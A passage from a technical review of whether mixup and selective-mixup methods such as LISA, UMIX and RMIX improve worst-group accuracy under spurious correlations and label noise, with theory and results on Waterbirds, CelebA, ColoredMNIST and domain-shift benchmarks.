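On each dataset, mixup raised accuracy on one class and lowered it on the other. Accuracy on the rarer class rose on CivilComments and MIMICNotes but fell on CelebA, so mixup did not consistently favour rare or common classes. Most of the changes are small, and variation between runs could explain some of them. The CivilComments estimates do fit the earlier explanation that mixup makes a classifier more likely to label a comment as toxic.

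The effect on a group can be larger than the effect on its class. In the same CelebA comparison, accuracy on blond hair fell by about 1.2 points, but worst-group accuracy fell by 4.8 points, from 62.6% to 57.8%. Average accuracy rose from 95.1% to 95.4%.

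## Does plain mixup protect the worst group when the labels are wrong?

Experiments so far have not shown that plain mixup protects the worst group when the labels are wrong. Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the training labels at random in two versions of Waterbirds and two of CelebA. Mixup had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on all four, although only the gap on Waterbirds is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On four other datasets, where the test pictures came from a new domain, mixup matched or beat ERM under label noise.

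### Why noise weakens the evidence from small groups

Suppose that a classifier can follow one of two rules. The true rule uses a feature that always indicates the correct class, such as the shape of a bird. The spurious rule uses the background, which matches the class in a share γ of the n training examples. A fraction η of the labels is wrong, regardless of the background. To fit the training set perfectly, the classifier has to memorise every example whose label contradicts its rule. For the true rule, those are the mislabelled examples:

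nη

For the spurious rule, they are the mislabelled examples with a matching background and the correctly labelled examples with a misleading one:

nγη + n(1 − γ)(1 − η)

The spurious rule therefore has more exceptions, and the difference is

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the expected numbers are:

| Noise rate | Exceptions to the true rule | Exceptions to the spurious rule | Difference |
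|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

Only the ten examples with a misleading background affect the difference, because the two rules agree on the other 990. At η = 0.25, an average of 7.5 of the ten keep their correct label, which the true rule predicts, and the other 2.5 have a wrong label that the spurious rule predicts. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images have a misleading background, so the true rule matches 240 more labels than the spurious rule without noise, 192 more on average at 10% noise, and 120 more at 25%.

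#### From the count to a theorem

Qiao and Low use a linear classifier with far more weights than examples to connect this count to training. Its inputs contain true features, spurious features and many nuisance features, which are random and unrelated to the class. In high dimensions, the nuisance parts of any two examples are almost perpendicular, so the classifier can use them to change its score for one example while hardly affecting the rest. Each example memorised this way adds about the same amount, C, to the squared length of the weight vector.

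Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit the training labels, so the number of exceptions matters. Let T be the squared length of the weights that the true rule needs for its own features, and S the corresponding figure for the spurious rule. The theorem states that, with high probability, the classifier with the spurious rule has the smaller weights overall if

T − S ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

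Suppose T − S equals 7C in the case with 1,000 examples. Without noise, the right-hand side is 10C and the true rule has the smaller weights. At noise rates above 15%, the right-hand side falls below 7C and the spurious rule has the smaller weights. More data favours the true rule, since with 10,000 examples the right-hand side is still 50C at 25% noise.

The theorem assumes that the true features separate the classes perfectly before the labels are corrupted, and that the spurious feature is the simpler one (T ≥ S). It compares only the two pure rules, but a classifier that uses some of each feature can have even smaller weights. The theorem therefore shows that ERM will not learn the true rule alone, but not how far the learned classifier will differ from that rule. It also assumes that every exception takes the same weight to fit, although overruling a confident prediction should take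 more weight than overruling a hesitant one.

In a simulation, Qiao and Low trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples with γ = 0.99, so the two small groups had only five examples each. The data had 3,000 nuisance features, and the true and spurious features were equal in number and variance. Without noise, the classifier was almost perfect even on the small groups. As the noise rate rose, error grew much faster on the small groups than on the large ones, as expected. More training data reduced the error on all groups.

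The preference for small weights can therefore help or harm. It steered ERM away from a faint background feature in Chidambaram and Ge's example with clean labels, but it can steer ERM towards the background when labels are noisy. Qiao and Low suspect that weight decay does little for small groups in that case.

### Does mixup make memorisation costly enough?

The theorem concerns ERM, but it suggests how mixup might help. The true rule has fewer exceptions, so raising C, the cost of memorising one example, favours it. Mixup's penalty on steep functions might raise C.

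Qiao and Low are sceptical, because memorising the wrong labels still lowers the mixup loss whenever the network has the capacity. They contrast mixup with the invariance methods IRM and V-REx, whose penalties can reverse the direction of training. With two classes, they show that IRM's update for a single example with label y is the ERM update multiplied by

1 + 2κs[σ(s) + sσ(s)(1 − σ(s)) − y]

where s is the score, σ(s) the predicted probability of class 1, and κ the strength of the penalty. For an example with the label 1, a score of 0.5 gives a probability of 62%. At κ = 100 the factor is then about −25, so training pushes the score back down instead of raising it further. V-REx does something similar for whole environments. If the loss in one environment falls far enough below the average, training raises it again.

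This analysis treats one example as a whole environment. In practice, IRM's penalty depends on an average over many examples, whose contributions can cancel. A network that has memorised all its training examples also makes both the IRM and V-REx penalties zero, because its loss is zero in every training environment. IRM and V-REx therefore make memorisation harder but do not rule it out, and mixup may do the same.

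#### The test on ColoredMNIST

Qiao and Low compared the methods on ColoredMNIST, training a small convolutional network for 5,000 steps without early stopping. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training data but only 10% of the test data. Accuracy on the test set is therefore mostly accuracy on the groups that are rare in training. The table also shows how many of the wrong training labels each network reproduced:

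| Noise rate | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, mixup | Test accuracy, IRM | Wrong labels reproduced, ERM | Wrong labels reproduced, mixup | Wrong labels reproduced, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.8% | – | – | – |
| 5% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 89.5% | 26.6% | 17.5% | 16.6% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 86.5% | 31.7% | 22.1% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 63.1% | 66.4% | 76.6% | 53.7% | 38.1% | 32.0% |
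| 25% | 39.5% | 24.7% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 77.7% | 26.8% |

With up to 15% label noise, mixup reproduced fewer wrong labels than ERM and was somewhat more accurate. At 5% noise it reproduced about as few as IRM, so a method can resist memorisation without an explicit penalty. At 25% noise, however, mixup was almost 15 points less accurate than ERM.

The way the dataset assigns colours may explain the reversal. The original version of ColoredMNIST adds the label errors first, then assigns colour based on the noisy label. Qiao and Low's results fit that design, because at every noise rate the best method scores a little below 100% minus the noise rate, as it would if the test labels contained the same errors. If they used that design, colour agrees with 85% of the training labels at every noise rate, while the digit's shape agrees with 95% of them at 5% noise and 75% at 25% noise, so colour predicts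 the training labels better than shape does once noise exceeds 15%.

A method that ignores individual labels and learns the strongest general pattern would then learn the colour. A classifier that used only colour would have a test accuracy of 10% and would reproduce 85% of the wrong labels without memorising any of them. Mixup's results at 25% noise are not far from this, with a test accuracy of 24.7% and 77.7% of the wrong labels reproduced. Resistance to memorisation therefore gives no protection when the wrong labels agree with the spurious feature. This case is harder than the one the theorem covers, which assumes that label errors are independent of the spurious feature.

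When Qiao and Low extended training to 20,000 steps, ERM, mixup and Group DRO memorised many wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties did not. Group DRO had done fairly well at 5,000 steps, so it seems to delay memorisation more than prevent it.

### Results on birds and faces

For the photograph tests, Qiao and Low trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, for up to 5,000 steps. For each method, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and repeated the search three times. They kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and models from early in training were eligible. Because they had added noise only to the training labels, this choice relied on correct labels as well as known groups, which many real projects lack.

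In Waterbirds and CelebA, each group is its own environment. The training procedure draws equally from all environments, so even ERM and mixup train on equal numbers from the four groups. Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, which are meant to be more realistic, have only two environments. Each contains half of every common group, while each rare group is split one-third to two-thirds between them. Drawing equally from these two environments therefore still leaves the rare groups underrepresented.

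The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard error over the three trials:

| Dataset | ERM, clean | Mixup, clean | ERM, 10% noise | Mixup, 10% noise | ERM, 25% noise | Mixup, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 ± 1.0 | 88.0 ± 0.4 | 61.4 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.9 | 48.8 ± 1.2 | 50.4 ± 0.1 |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 64.6 ± 0.5 | 61.8 ± 2.0 | 50.4 ± 0.9 | 51.3 ± 1.5 |
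| CelebA | 88.1 ± 1.2 | 86.9 ± 0.5 | 63.1 ± 1.1 | 61.7 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 1.2 | 49.5 ± 0.5 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 ± 2.9 | 71.1 ± 1.2 | 65.4 ± 1.9 | 64.6 ± 1.8 | 55.0 ± 1.7 | 52.6 ± 1.7 |

With clean labels, the two methods were close, and mixup was slightly ahead on Waterbirds. At 10% noise, mixup was behind on every dataset. The 4.5-point gap on Waterbirds is 2.8 times its standard error, but with only three trials per method, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty. The other three gaps could easily have arisen by chance.

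At 10% noise, mixup was 2.4 points behind on average across the four datasets. The standard error is about 1.1 points if we treat the datasets as independent, though they are not quite, because Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ reuse the same pictures. The results are reasonable evidence against a substantial benefit and weaker evidence of harm.

The CelebA row is also uncertain. The paper's detailed results give mixup 87.6% with clean labels and 63.0% at 10% noise, and they attribute the figures shown here, 86.9% and 61.7%, to IRM. One of the two tables seems to have the names of three methods switched. If the detailed results are right, mixup and ERM were practically equal on CelebA at 10% noise, and the average gap shrinks to 2.1 points.

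At 25% noise, most of the figures are close to the 50% that guessing would give with two classes, so differences between methods mean very little.

#### Was there an average gain to share?

Mixup did not improve average accuracy in these experiments either:

| Dataset | ERM, clean | Mixup, clean | ERM, 10% noise | Mixup, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.9% | 92.6% | 63.6% | 62.2% |
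| Waterbirds+ | 90.3% | 89.7% | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| CelebA | 93.5% | 93.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| CelebA+ | 91.9% | 91.6% | 76.2% | 76.6% |

Qiao and Low's networks were pretrained and their training could be stopped early, unlike the CIFAR-10 networks that gained so much from mixup, so there was less room for mixup to help. In this setup mixup protected neither average accuracy nor the worst group, so the experiments don't show it raising average accuracy under noise without a matching gain for the worst group.

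The averages also conflict with the theory that noise hurts small groups most. On CelebA+, 10% noise lowered ERM's average accuracy by 15.7 points and its worst-group accuracy by only 6.3. Blond men make up about 1% of the pictures, so the fall in the average must come almost entirely from the common groups. On Waterbirds+, average and worst-group accuracy both fell by about 17 points. This may be partly because models were chosen by worst-group accuracy, which favours models that do about equally well on all groups. On Waterbirds and CelebA, balanced sampling also removes most of the spurious correlation that the theory depends on.

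#### How much did these networks memorise?

At 10% noise on Waterbirds, the ERM networks reproduced 33.4% of the wrong labels and the mixup networks 34.9%. On Waterbirds+, the figures were 28.3% and 28.2%. Ordinary mistakes, rather than memorisation, could account for nearly all of the wrong labels that ERM reproduced. With two classes, every ordinary mistake on a mislabelled picture reproduces its wrong label, and ERM misclassified 36.4% of the test pictures on Waterbirds and 26.5% on Waterbirds+.

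Qiao and Low also think memorisation is less severe on these datasets because of early stopping and pretraining. If the networks memorised few wrong labels, mixup had little to prevent. But then the steep fall in accuracy at 10% noise has no good explanation.

Balanced sampling may have contributed. With 16 pictures from each group at every step, a full run of 5,000 steps would use each of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land about 1,400 times, but each picture of a landbird on land only about 23 times. At 10% noise, the five or six wrong labels in the small group would have as much total weight as the 350 or so in the large one. Mixup combines the small group's pictures with new partners each time, but the same few wrong labels are still used repeatedly.

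#### Text

Qiao and Low tested the other methods on CivilComments but left mixup out because it cannot average words directly. With four groups based on whether a comment mentions a Black identity, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.8% to 67.9% at 10% label noise and 55.4% at 25%. Qiao and Low could have mixed examples inside the network instead. This helped the worst group in Yao and colleagues' test without added noise, so it would be worth testing with noisy labels.

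### Why did mixup do better in new domains?

Qiao and Low's other four image datasets involve domain shift. PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles. TerraIncognita consists of wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. For each dataset, Qiao and Low trained on three domains, tested on the fourth, and repeated this until every domain had been the test domain once. They chose the settings using 20% of the test data and did not stop training early. The table gives the average accuracy over the four test domains, in per cent:

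| Dataset | Classes | ERM, 10% noise | Mixup, 10% noise | ERM, 25% noise | Mixup, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 82.0 ± 0.5 | 83.6 ± 0.1 | 74.5 ± 0.6 | 75.2 ± 0.9 |
| VLCS | 5 | 75.0 ± 0.3 | 75.5 ± 0.2 | 71.9 ± 0.6 | 71.9 ± 0.5 |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 62.2 ± 0.1 | 63.9 ± 0.1 | 54.9 ± 0.3 | 57.5 ± 0.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | 52.1 ± 0.5 | 53.2 ± 1.2 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 51.3 ± 1.0 |

Mixup had the highest accuracy of the five methods in every test in the main comparison, though it tied with ERM on VLCS at 25% noise. In a further test on PACS at 25% noise, two other methods, CORAL and Fish, did better than mixup. Mixup's gains over ERM are many times their standard error on OfficeHome, and about three times their standard error on PACS at 10% noise and TerraIncognita at 25% noise. The other differences between mixup and ERM could be due to chance.

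The gain on TerraIncognita at 25% noise comes mostly from one camera location, where mixup raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.2%. At two of the other three locations, mixup was slightly less accurate than ERM.

These averages are not comparable with worst-group accuracy. A closer equivalent is the lowest accuracy over the four test domains, which we can read off the detailed results:

| Dataset | ERM, 10% noise | Mixup, 10% noise | ERM, 25% noise | Mixup, 25% noise |
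|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 75.3% | 76.0% | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| VLCS | 64.4% | 65.5% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| OfficeHome | 47.4% | 51.8% | 41.3% | 42.0% |
| TerraIncognita | 40.5% | 40.6% | 37.2% | 40.2% |

On this measure, mixup's only gain clearly larger than chance is 4.4 points on OfficeHome at 10% noise, but it did not do noticeably worse on any dataset. Averaging over a poor worst case therefore does not fully explain why the two sets of experiments differ. The comparison is still imperfect because each domain's figure comes from a different trained model, whereas worst-group accuracy describes a single model.

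#### Possible reasons

Early stopping is one possible explanation for why mixup's effect varied across datasets. Qiao and Low used it on Waterbirds and CelebA, where mixup did not help, but not on the domain-shift datasets or ColoredMNIST, where mixup usually did. On CIFAR-10, stopping ERM early would have closed much of its gap with mixup, so the two defences overlap. Nobody has run Qiao and Low's comparison both with and without early stopping, so this explanation remains a guess.

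The number of classes also differs. Waterbirds, CelebA and ColoredMNIST have two, so a wrong label can only be the other class. In OfficeHome, the errors spread over 64 other classes, and mixup seems to work best against errors that are spread out. VLCS has the fewest classes of the domain-shift datasets and showed the smallest gains, but four datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

The two problems also require different things from the network. A network trained on photos and paintings that has to recognise sketches may benefit from any extra variety in its training pictures, and blends of two styles provide some. To classify waterbirds on land correctly, a network has to stop relying on the background, and mixing does not weaken the link between background and label. If both are coded as +1 or −1, random mixing with a fixed λ multiplies their covariance and both of their variances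 by the same factor, λ² + (1 − λ)², so their correlation is unchanged.

Finally, mixup's gains in new domains may have little to do with label noise. The domain-shift comparison has no results for clean labels, so mixup may simply be a useful augmentation for these datasets. As noise rose from 10% to 25%, its lead over ERM grew on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita but shrank on PACS and VLCS.

### Later experiments

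Later work has repeated only part of the domain-shift comparison. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) flipped 25% of the labels on PACS and found an average accuracy of 76.7% for ERM and 77.9% for mixup. On VLCS, the figures were 77.4% and 77.2%. This agrees with Qiao and Low's finding of a small gain on PACS and little or none on VLCS. ERM++, a version of ERM with better training settings, reached 82.4% on PACS, a much larger gain than mixup's.

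VLCS may be a poor test because its original labels were unreliable. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, checked the dataset and counted about a third of its images as noisy. Of its four collections, LabelMe had about 60% noisy images and Caltech101 had almost none. Many of the noisy images show several kinds of object, such as a person next to a car, but have only one label. The nominal noise rate of 10% therefore understates the real one. The test labels have the same problem, which limits how much any method can outperform the others.

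In the same study, 40% asymmetric noise on OfficeHome reduced ERM's accuracy from 80.6% to 57.8% on new pictures from the training domains and from 65.6% to 46.6% on unseen domains. As in Qiao and Low's results on CelebA+, accuracy did not fall more on the harder test. The study did not include mixup.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, returned to worst-group accuracy and described the combination of spurious features and label noise as largely underexplored. They did not test plain mixup, but their results show how much accuracy a method can keep. The table compares Group DRO with their own method, POTER, under symmetric noise:

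| Dataset | Method | Clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

Mislabelled examples have a high loss, which distorts the weights in Group DRO. POTER instead sets weights using a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. It measures how closely each training picture resembles validation pictures of the same labelled class, mainly those from the rare groups. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" doesn't look much like a real waterbird on land, so it gets a low weight. POTER then trains the model as usual on the weighted examples.

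At 10% noise on Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 72.9% here and 61.9% in Qiao and Low's experiments. The training setup therefore changed the same method's result by 11 points, more than twice the largest gap between ERM and mixup.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that another reweighting method loses only a little worst-group accuracy when up to 40% of the labels in the data it reweights are wrong. This method also depends on a separate, carefully labelled set with known groups.

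Both methods change how much each example counts, but plain mixup does not. *UMIX* (2022) suggests this may be why plain mixup failed to raise worst-group accuracy with clean labels. With random pairing, the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds contribute on average 1.2% of the training signal, the same as without mixing. Wrong labels also keep their full share of the weight.

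## Does choosing which examples to mix lower worst-group error?

When the labels are clean, methods that choose which examples to mix have much lower worst-group error than ERM or plain mixup. Most of the improvement seems to come from a side effect of choosing pairs, which is that rare examples appear more often in training. Ordinary resampling has the same effect without mixing, though on some datasets mixing lowers the error further. Label noise is likely to undermine these methods, because a small group can fill up with mislabelled examples from a large one.

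### How LISA chooses pairs

Yao and colleagues call their method LISA (learning invariant predictors with selective augmentation). It needs to know the domain of every training example, which on Waterbirds is the background. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a minibatch, and draw λ from a Beta(2, 2) distribution.
2. Choose one of two pairing rules at random.
3. Under the same-class rule, give each example a partner of the same class from a different domain. Under the same-domain rule, give it a partner of a different class from the same domain.
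4. Mix the inputs and labels of each pair as in plain mixup, and update the network.

The same-class rule might blend a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land. The label stays 100% "waterbird" while the background becomes part water and part land, so the background no longer indicates the class. The same-domain rule might blend a waterbird and a landbird that are both on land. With λ = 0.7, the label is 70% "waterbird" and 30% "landbird". The background is land for any λ, so only the birds help predict the label.

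Yao and colleagues used the two rules equally often on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CivilComments, which has eight domains instead of two, they used only the same-class rule. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 88.0 ± 1.3% | 83.3 ± 2.8% | 69.2 ± 0.9% |
| Reweighting with plain mixup | 85.6 ± 1.0% | 88.0 ± 0.3% | 66.1 ± 1.4% |
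| Reweighting with mixing inside each group | 87.1 ± 0.6% | 87.8 ± 0.6% | 69.3 ± 1.1% |
| LISA | 89.2 ± 0.6% | 89.3 ± 1.1% | 72.6 ± 0.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6 ± 1.1% | 87.2 ± 1.6% | 70.0 ± 2.0% |

Reweighting accounts for most of the gain over ERM. On Waterbirds, it raises worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%, and LISA's further 1.2 points could be due to chance. On CelebA, mixing clearly helps, since plain mixup adds 4.7 points to reweighting, but LISA's choice of pairs adds only another 1.3. CivilComments gives the best evidence for choosing pairs, because plain mixup lowers worst-group accuracy when added to reweighting, while LISA beats reweighting by 3.4 points.

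Reweighting is a fairer baseline for LISA than ERM is, because LISA also balances the groups. Yao and colleagues drew a batch from every group at each step, which gave rare groups more influence than their size would, even without mixing.

In another test, every group had the same number of examples, which removes the correlation between class and domain. Plain mixup then reached 88.2% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 87.2% for LISA and 88.1% and 86.1% for ERM. Restricting the pairs seems to have no advantage once there is no correlation to remove. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where LISA beats reweighting with plain mixup by 3.6 points on Waterbirds, so the order of the two methods may depend on how the groups are balanced.

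LISA's outputs contained less information about the domain than ERM's. On ColoredMNIST, a simple model predicted the domain with 58.4% accuracy from LISA's outputs and 82.9% from ERM's. On Waterbirds, the figures were 90.3% and 95.0%.

The same-class rule also helped under domain shift. On MetaShift, Yao and colleagues varied how much the settings in the training pictures of dogs differed from the settings in the test pictures. LISA beat ERM by 1.2 points when the difference was smallest and by 4.3 points when it was largest.

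### What does the theorem about LISA prove?

Yao and colleagues prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than both ERM and plain mixup in a simple model. The model has two classes and two domains, and each class and each domain makes up half of the data. Each group's features follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The two small groups each make up a share π < 1/4 of the data. The classifier is linear and minimises squared loss.

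Let Δ be the difference between the two class means within a domain, which is the same in both domains, and let δ be the difference between the domain means within a class. The best rule that works in both domains depends only on Δ. ERM, however, sees the difference between the overall class means:

Δ̃ = Δ + (1 − 4π)δ

When π is small, this includes almost all of the difference between the domains. With squared loss and unlimited data, plain mixup gives the same linear classifier as ERM. Under LISA's same-class rule, each class is on average an equal blend of the two domains, so δ cancels out of the difference between the classes.

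The theorem has strict conditions. It allows for a sampling error of order

(p log n)/n + p/(πn)

where p is the number of features, so the small groups must have many more examples than there are features. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features.

Another condition limits how far apart the overall class means can be, to less than about 1.1 standard deviations when λ is drawn from Beta(2, 2). Under that limit, no linear classifier could have an average accuracy above about 71% if the small groups are tiny, whereas ERM reached 97% on Waterbirds.

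The theorem also requires Δ and δ to point partly in opposite directions, measured relative to Σ. This excludes the simplest case, in which the object's features are unrelated to the background's. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so LISA may still beat ERM when they fail.

### Is it the mixing or the resampling?

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, point out that choosing which examples to pair changes how often each kind appears. On Waterbirds, 77% of the training images show landbirds and 23% waterbirds. If every image gets a partner of the other class, 23% of the partners are landbirds and 77% are waterbirds, so each class makes up exactly half of the paired images.

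With more classes, pairing across classes reduces the imbalance without removing it. Teney and colleagues assume that the partner's class is equally likely to be any of the others. With C classes, each class's distance from an equal share then shrinks by the factor

(C − 2)/(2(C − 1))

which is 0 for two classes, 1/4 for three, and close to 1/2 for many. Class shares of 70%, 20% and 10% become 42.5%, 30% and 27.5%.

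LISA's rules also change the balance between groups. We can calculate their effect on Waterbirds from the group sizes, if the first image of each pair comes at random from the whole training set:

| Pairing | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0% | 22.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Same class, other background | 38.4% | 11.6% | 38.4% | 11.6% |
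| Same background, other class | 37.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 37.1% |

Choosing pairs by either of LISA's rules is enough to stop the background from predicting the class, even before the examples are mixed.

#### Selecting pairs without mixing them

To separate the effect of selection from that of mixing, Teney and colleagues selected pairs by LISA's rules and several others, but put the two examples of each pair into the minibatch unmixed. They dropped half the examples at random to keep the minibatch at its usual size. Any difference from ERM must therefore come from the selection. They ran each method nine times on five datasets.

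On Waterbirds, the best rule was to pair examples of different classes that had the same background. It worked about equally well with and without mixing, and no better than drawing all four groups equally often, so resampling seems to explain the whole gain. In the main experiments, Teney and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the fixed features of a pretrained network, so mixup had little memorisation to prevent. However, training the whole network gave similar results.

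The same rule was also the best on CivilComments, where it worked better without mixing. None of the variants beat resampling the groups equally.

Mixing helped on two other datasets, but its effect was largely separate from the choice of pairs. One task was to predict from hospital records whether a patient would be readmitted within 15 days, and the other was to assign research papers to 172 categories by their titles. Plain mixup and selecting pairs without mixing each improved on ERM in both tasks, and selective mixup roughly combined the two gains.

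Yearbook, a collection of school portraits labelled male or female, gives the clearest evidence that mixing chosen pairs helps independently of resampling. The training portraits date from 1930 to 1970 and the test portraits from later decades. Mixing pairs of the same class worked much better than ERM, while plain mixup did slightly worse than ERM. Pairing within a class leaves the class proportions unchanged, so resampling can't explain the gain. Combining same-class mixing with equal sampling of the classes gave the best result.

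#### When would resampling do harm?

Resampling helps only if the test data are more balanced than the training data. Worst-group accuracy meets this condition by design, because each group counts equally regardless of size. On Yearbook, the classes happen to be more balanced in the later decades, which are normally the test data. When Teney and colleagues instead trained on the later portraits and tested on the earlier ones, the methods that had improved accuracy reduced it.

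Teney and colleagues tested only datasets on which selective mixup had already done well, and they left out CelebA, where Yao and colleagues found that mixing improved most on reweighting alone. On CivilComments, they used a very small, two-layer language model, which may be why they found no benefit from mixing while Yao and colleagues did. They also studied only the basic form of selective mixup, without the extra penalties that some later methods add to the loss.

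### Giving more weight to difficult examples

*UMIX* keeps random pairs but gives more weight to examples that seem difficult. It first trains a network with ERM and records which training examples the network misclassifies in each epoch, leaving out the earliest ones. If uᵢ is the share of the recorded epochs in which example i was misclassified, its weight is

wᵢ = 1 + c · uᵢ

where c is a constant that the user chooses. A second network then trains on random mixtures with the loss

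wᵢλℓ(f(x̃), yᵢ) + wⱼ(1 − λ)ℓ(f(x̃), yⱼ)

Han, Liang and colleagues (2023) show in *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* that these weights change both a mixture's importance and its effective label. If a waterbird on land has weight 4 and a landbird on land has weight 1, an equal blend of the two has a total weight of 2.5 and an effective label of 80% "waterbird" instead of 50%.

*Reweighted Mixup* also introduces RMIX, which can use known groups. It then weights each example by exp(C/√n), where n is the number of training examples in its group and C is another constant to choose. With C = 10, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 3.8 and a landbird on land a weight of 1.2.

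The next table compares their worst-group accuracy with that of Just Train Twice, an earlier method that trains a first network and then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples that the first got wrong:

| Method | Groups known in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.0% | 81.1% | 67.4% |
| UMIX | No | 90.0% | 85.3% | 70.1% |
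| RMIX | Yes | 91.6% | 90.6% | 73.3% |

UMIX did better than reweighting with known groups on all three datasets, though by less than a percentage point on CivilComments. It still used group labels on the validation set to choose the final model. Without those labels, worst-group accuracy fell only to 88.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA.

RMIX scored slightly higher than LISA on all three. Han and colleagues tuned their own method with an automatic search and took most of the other results from earlier papers, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that RMIX is better.

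#### Just Mix Once

Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues (2022), in *Just Mix Once*, combine the search for difficult examples with same-class mixing. They train a network briefly, then mix the training examples it misclassifies with correctly classified ones from the same class. They expect a briefly trained network to rely on the background, so most of its mistakes should come from the small groups.

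When only the validation set had group labels, Just Mix Once reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 82.8% for Just Train Twice. Giannone and colleagues reported the best of five runs for both methods, so these figures are probably too high. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, the two methods were nearly equal, at 72.5% and 72.6%.

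Giannone and colleagues also tested both methods using exact information about which examples belong to the small groups. Just Train Twice then fell to 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, while Just Mix Once reached 86.1% and 85.6%. They attribute the fall to excessive copying of the small groups. Just Mix Once did not have this problem, perhaps because the network never trained on the same mixture twice.

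The method is presented as an alternative to oversampling, but its pairs also resample the data. Each mixture has one example from each part, so the difficult examples supply half of the training material on average, however few there are. The comparisons did not include the same pairs without mixing, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from mixing.

#### Correcting the scores as well

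*Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses mixing to create more varied examples for small groups, and also changes the loss. During training, the method adds the logarithm of each group's estimated share to the network's score for the corresponding class. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1, and ln 62 is about 4.1. For a picture of a waterbird on land, the network must therefore score "waterbird" about 4.1 higher than "landbird" to make the two classes equally likely in the loss.

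When only 0.5% of the training examples came from the small groups, the two techniques together improved on the best earlier method by 6.0 points on a version of ColoredMNIST and by 4.6 points on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

### Mixing when only the last layer changes

Retraining only the last layer of a network is a way to improve worst-group accuracy with little compute. The rest of the network stays fixed and supplies the features for a new linear classifier. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, compare three ways to train that classifier: reweighting the groups, reducing every group to the size of the smallest, and mixing examples of the same class from different domains.

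Their model resembles the one behind the theorem about LISA, with Gaussian groups, a shared covariance matrix and squared loss, but they assume that Δ and δ are unrelated, the case that the theorem excludes. With unlimited data, all three methods then have exactly the same worst-group error, which is lower than ERM's. The three methods' weight vectors all point in the direction Σ⁻¹Δ and differ only in length, so the classifiers have the same decision boundary. ERM's weights also include a part that depends on the domain.

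Welfert and colleagues then tested the methods on real features, using logistic regression with a strong penalty on the weights. The table gives worst-group error, so lower is better, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Method | ColoredMNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.1 ± 0.0% | 56.7 ± 0.0% | 14.5 ± 0.0% |
| Reweighting | 5.4 ± 0.0% | 21.7 ± 0.0% | 10.0 ± 0.0% |
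| Reducing the groups | 7.0 ± 0.4% | 19.3 ± 3.1% | 9.9 ± 0.8% |
| Same-class mixing | 6.2 ± 0.4% | 22.9 ± 1.5% | 10.0 ± 0.7% |

Mixing had no clear advantage on any of the datasets. This supports the resampling explanation for linear classifiers on fixed features, but it is weak evidence about deep networks that can memorise their training examples. In a simulation with very few examples, mixing and reweighting both did better than shrinking the groups, which discards data.

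### What does label noise do to the choice of pairs?

LISA finds the members of a small group by their class labels, so wrong labels can put the wrong examples in that group. To estimate how serious this could be, we calculated the figures below from the Waterbirds group sizes; they are not experimental results. We assumed symmetric noise, correctly recorded backgrounds and groups defined by the noisy labels.

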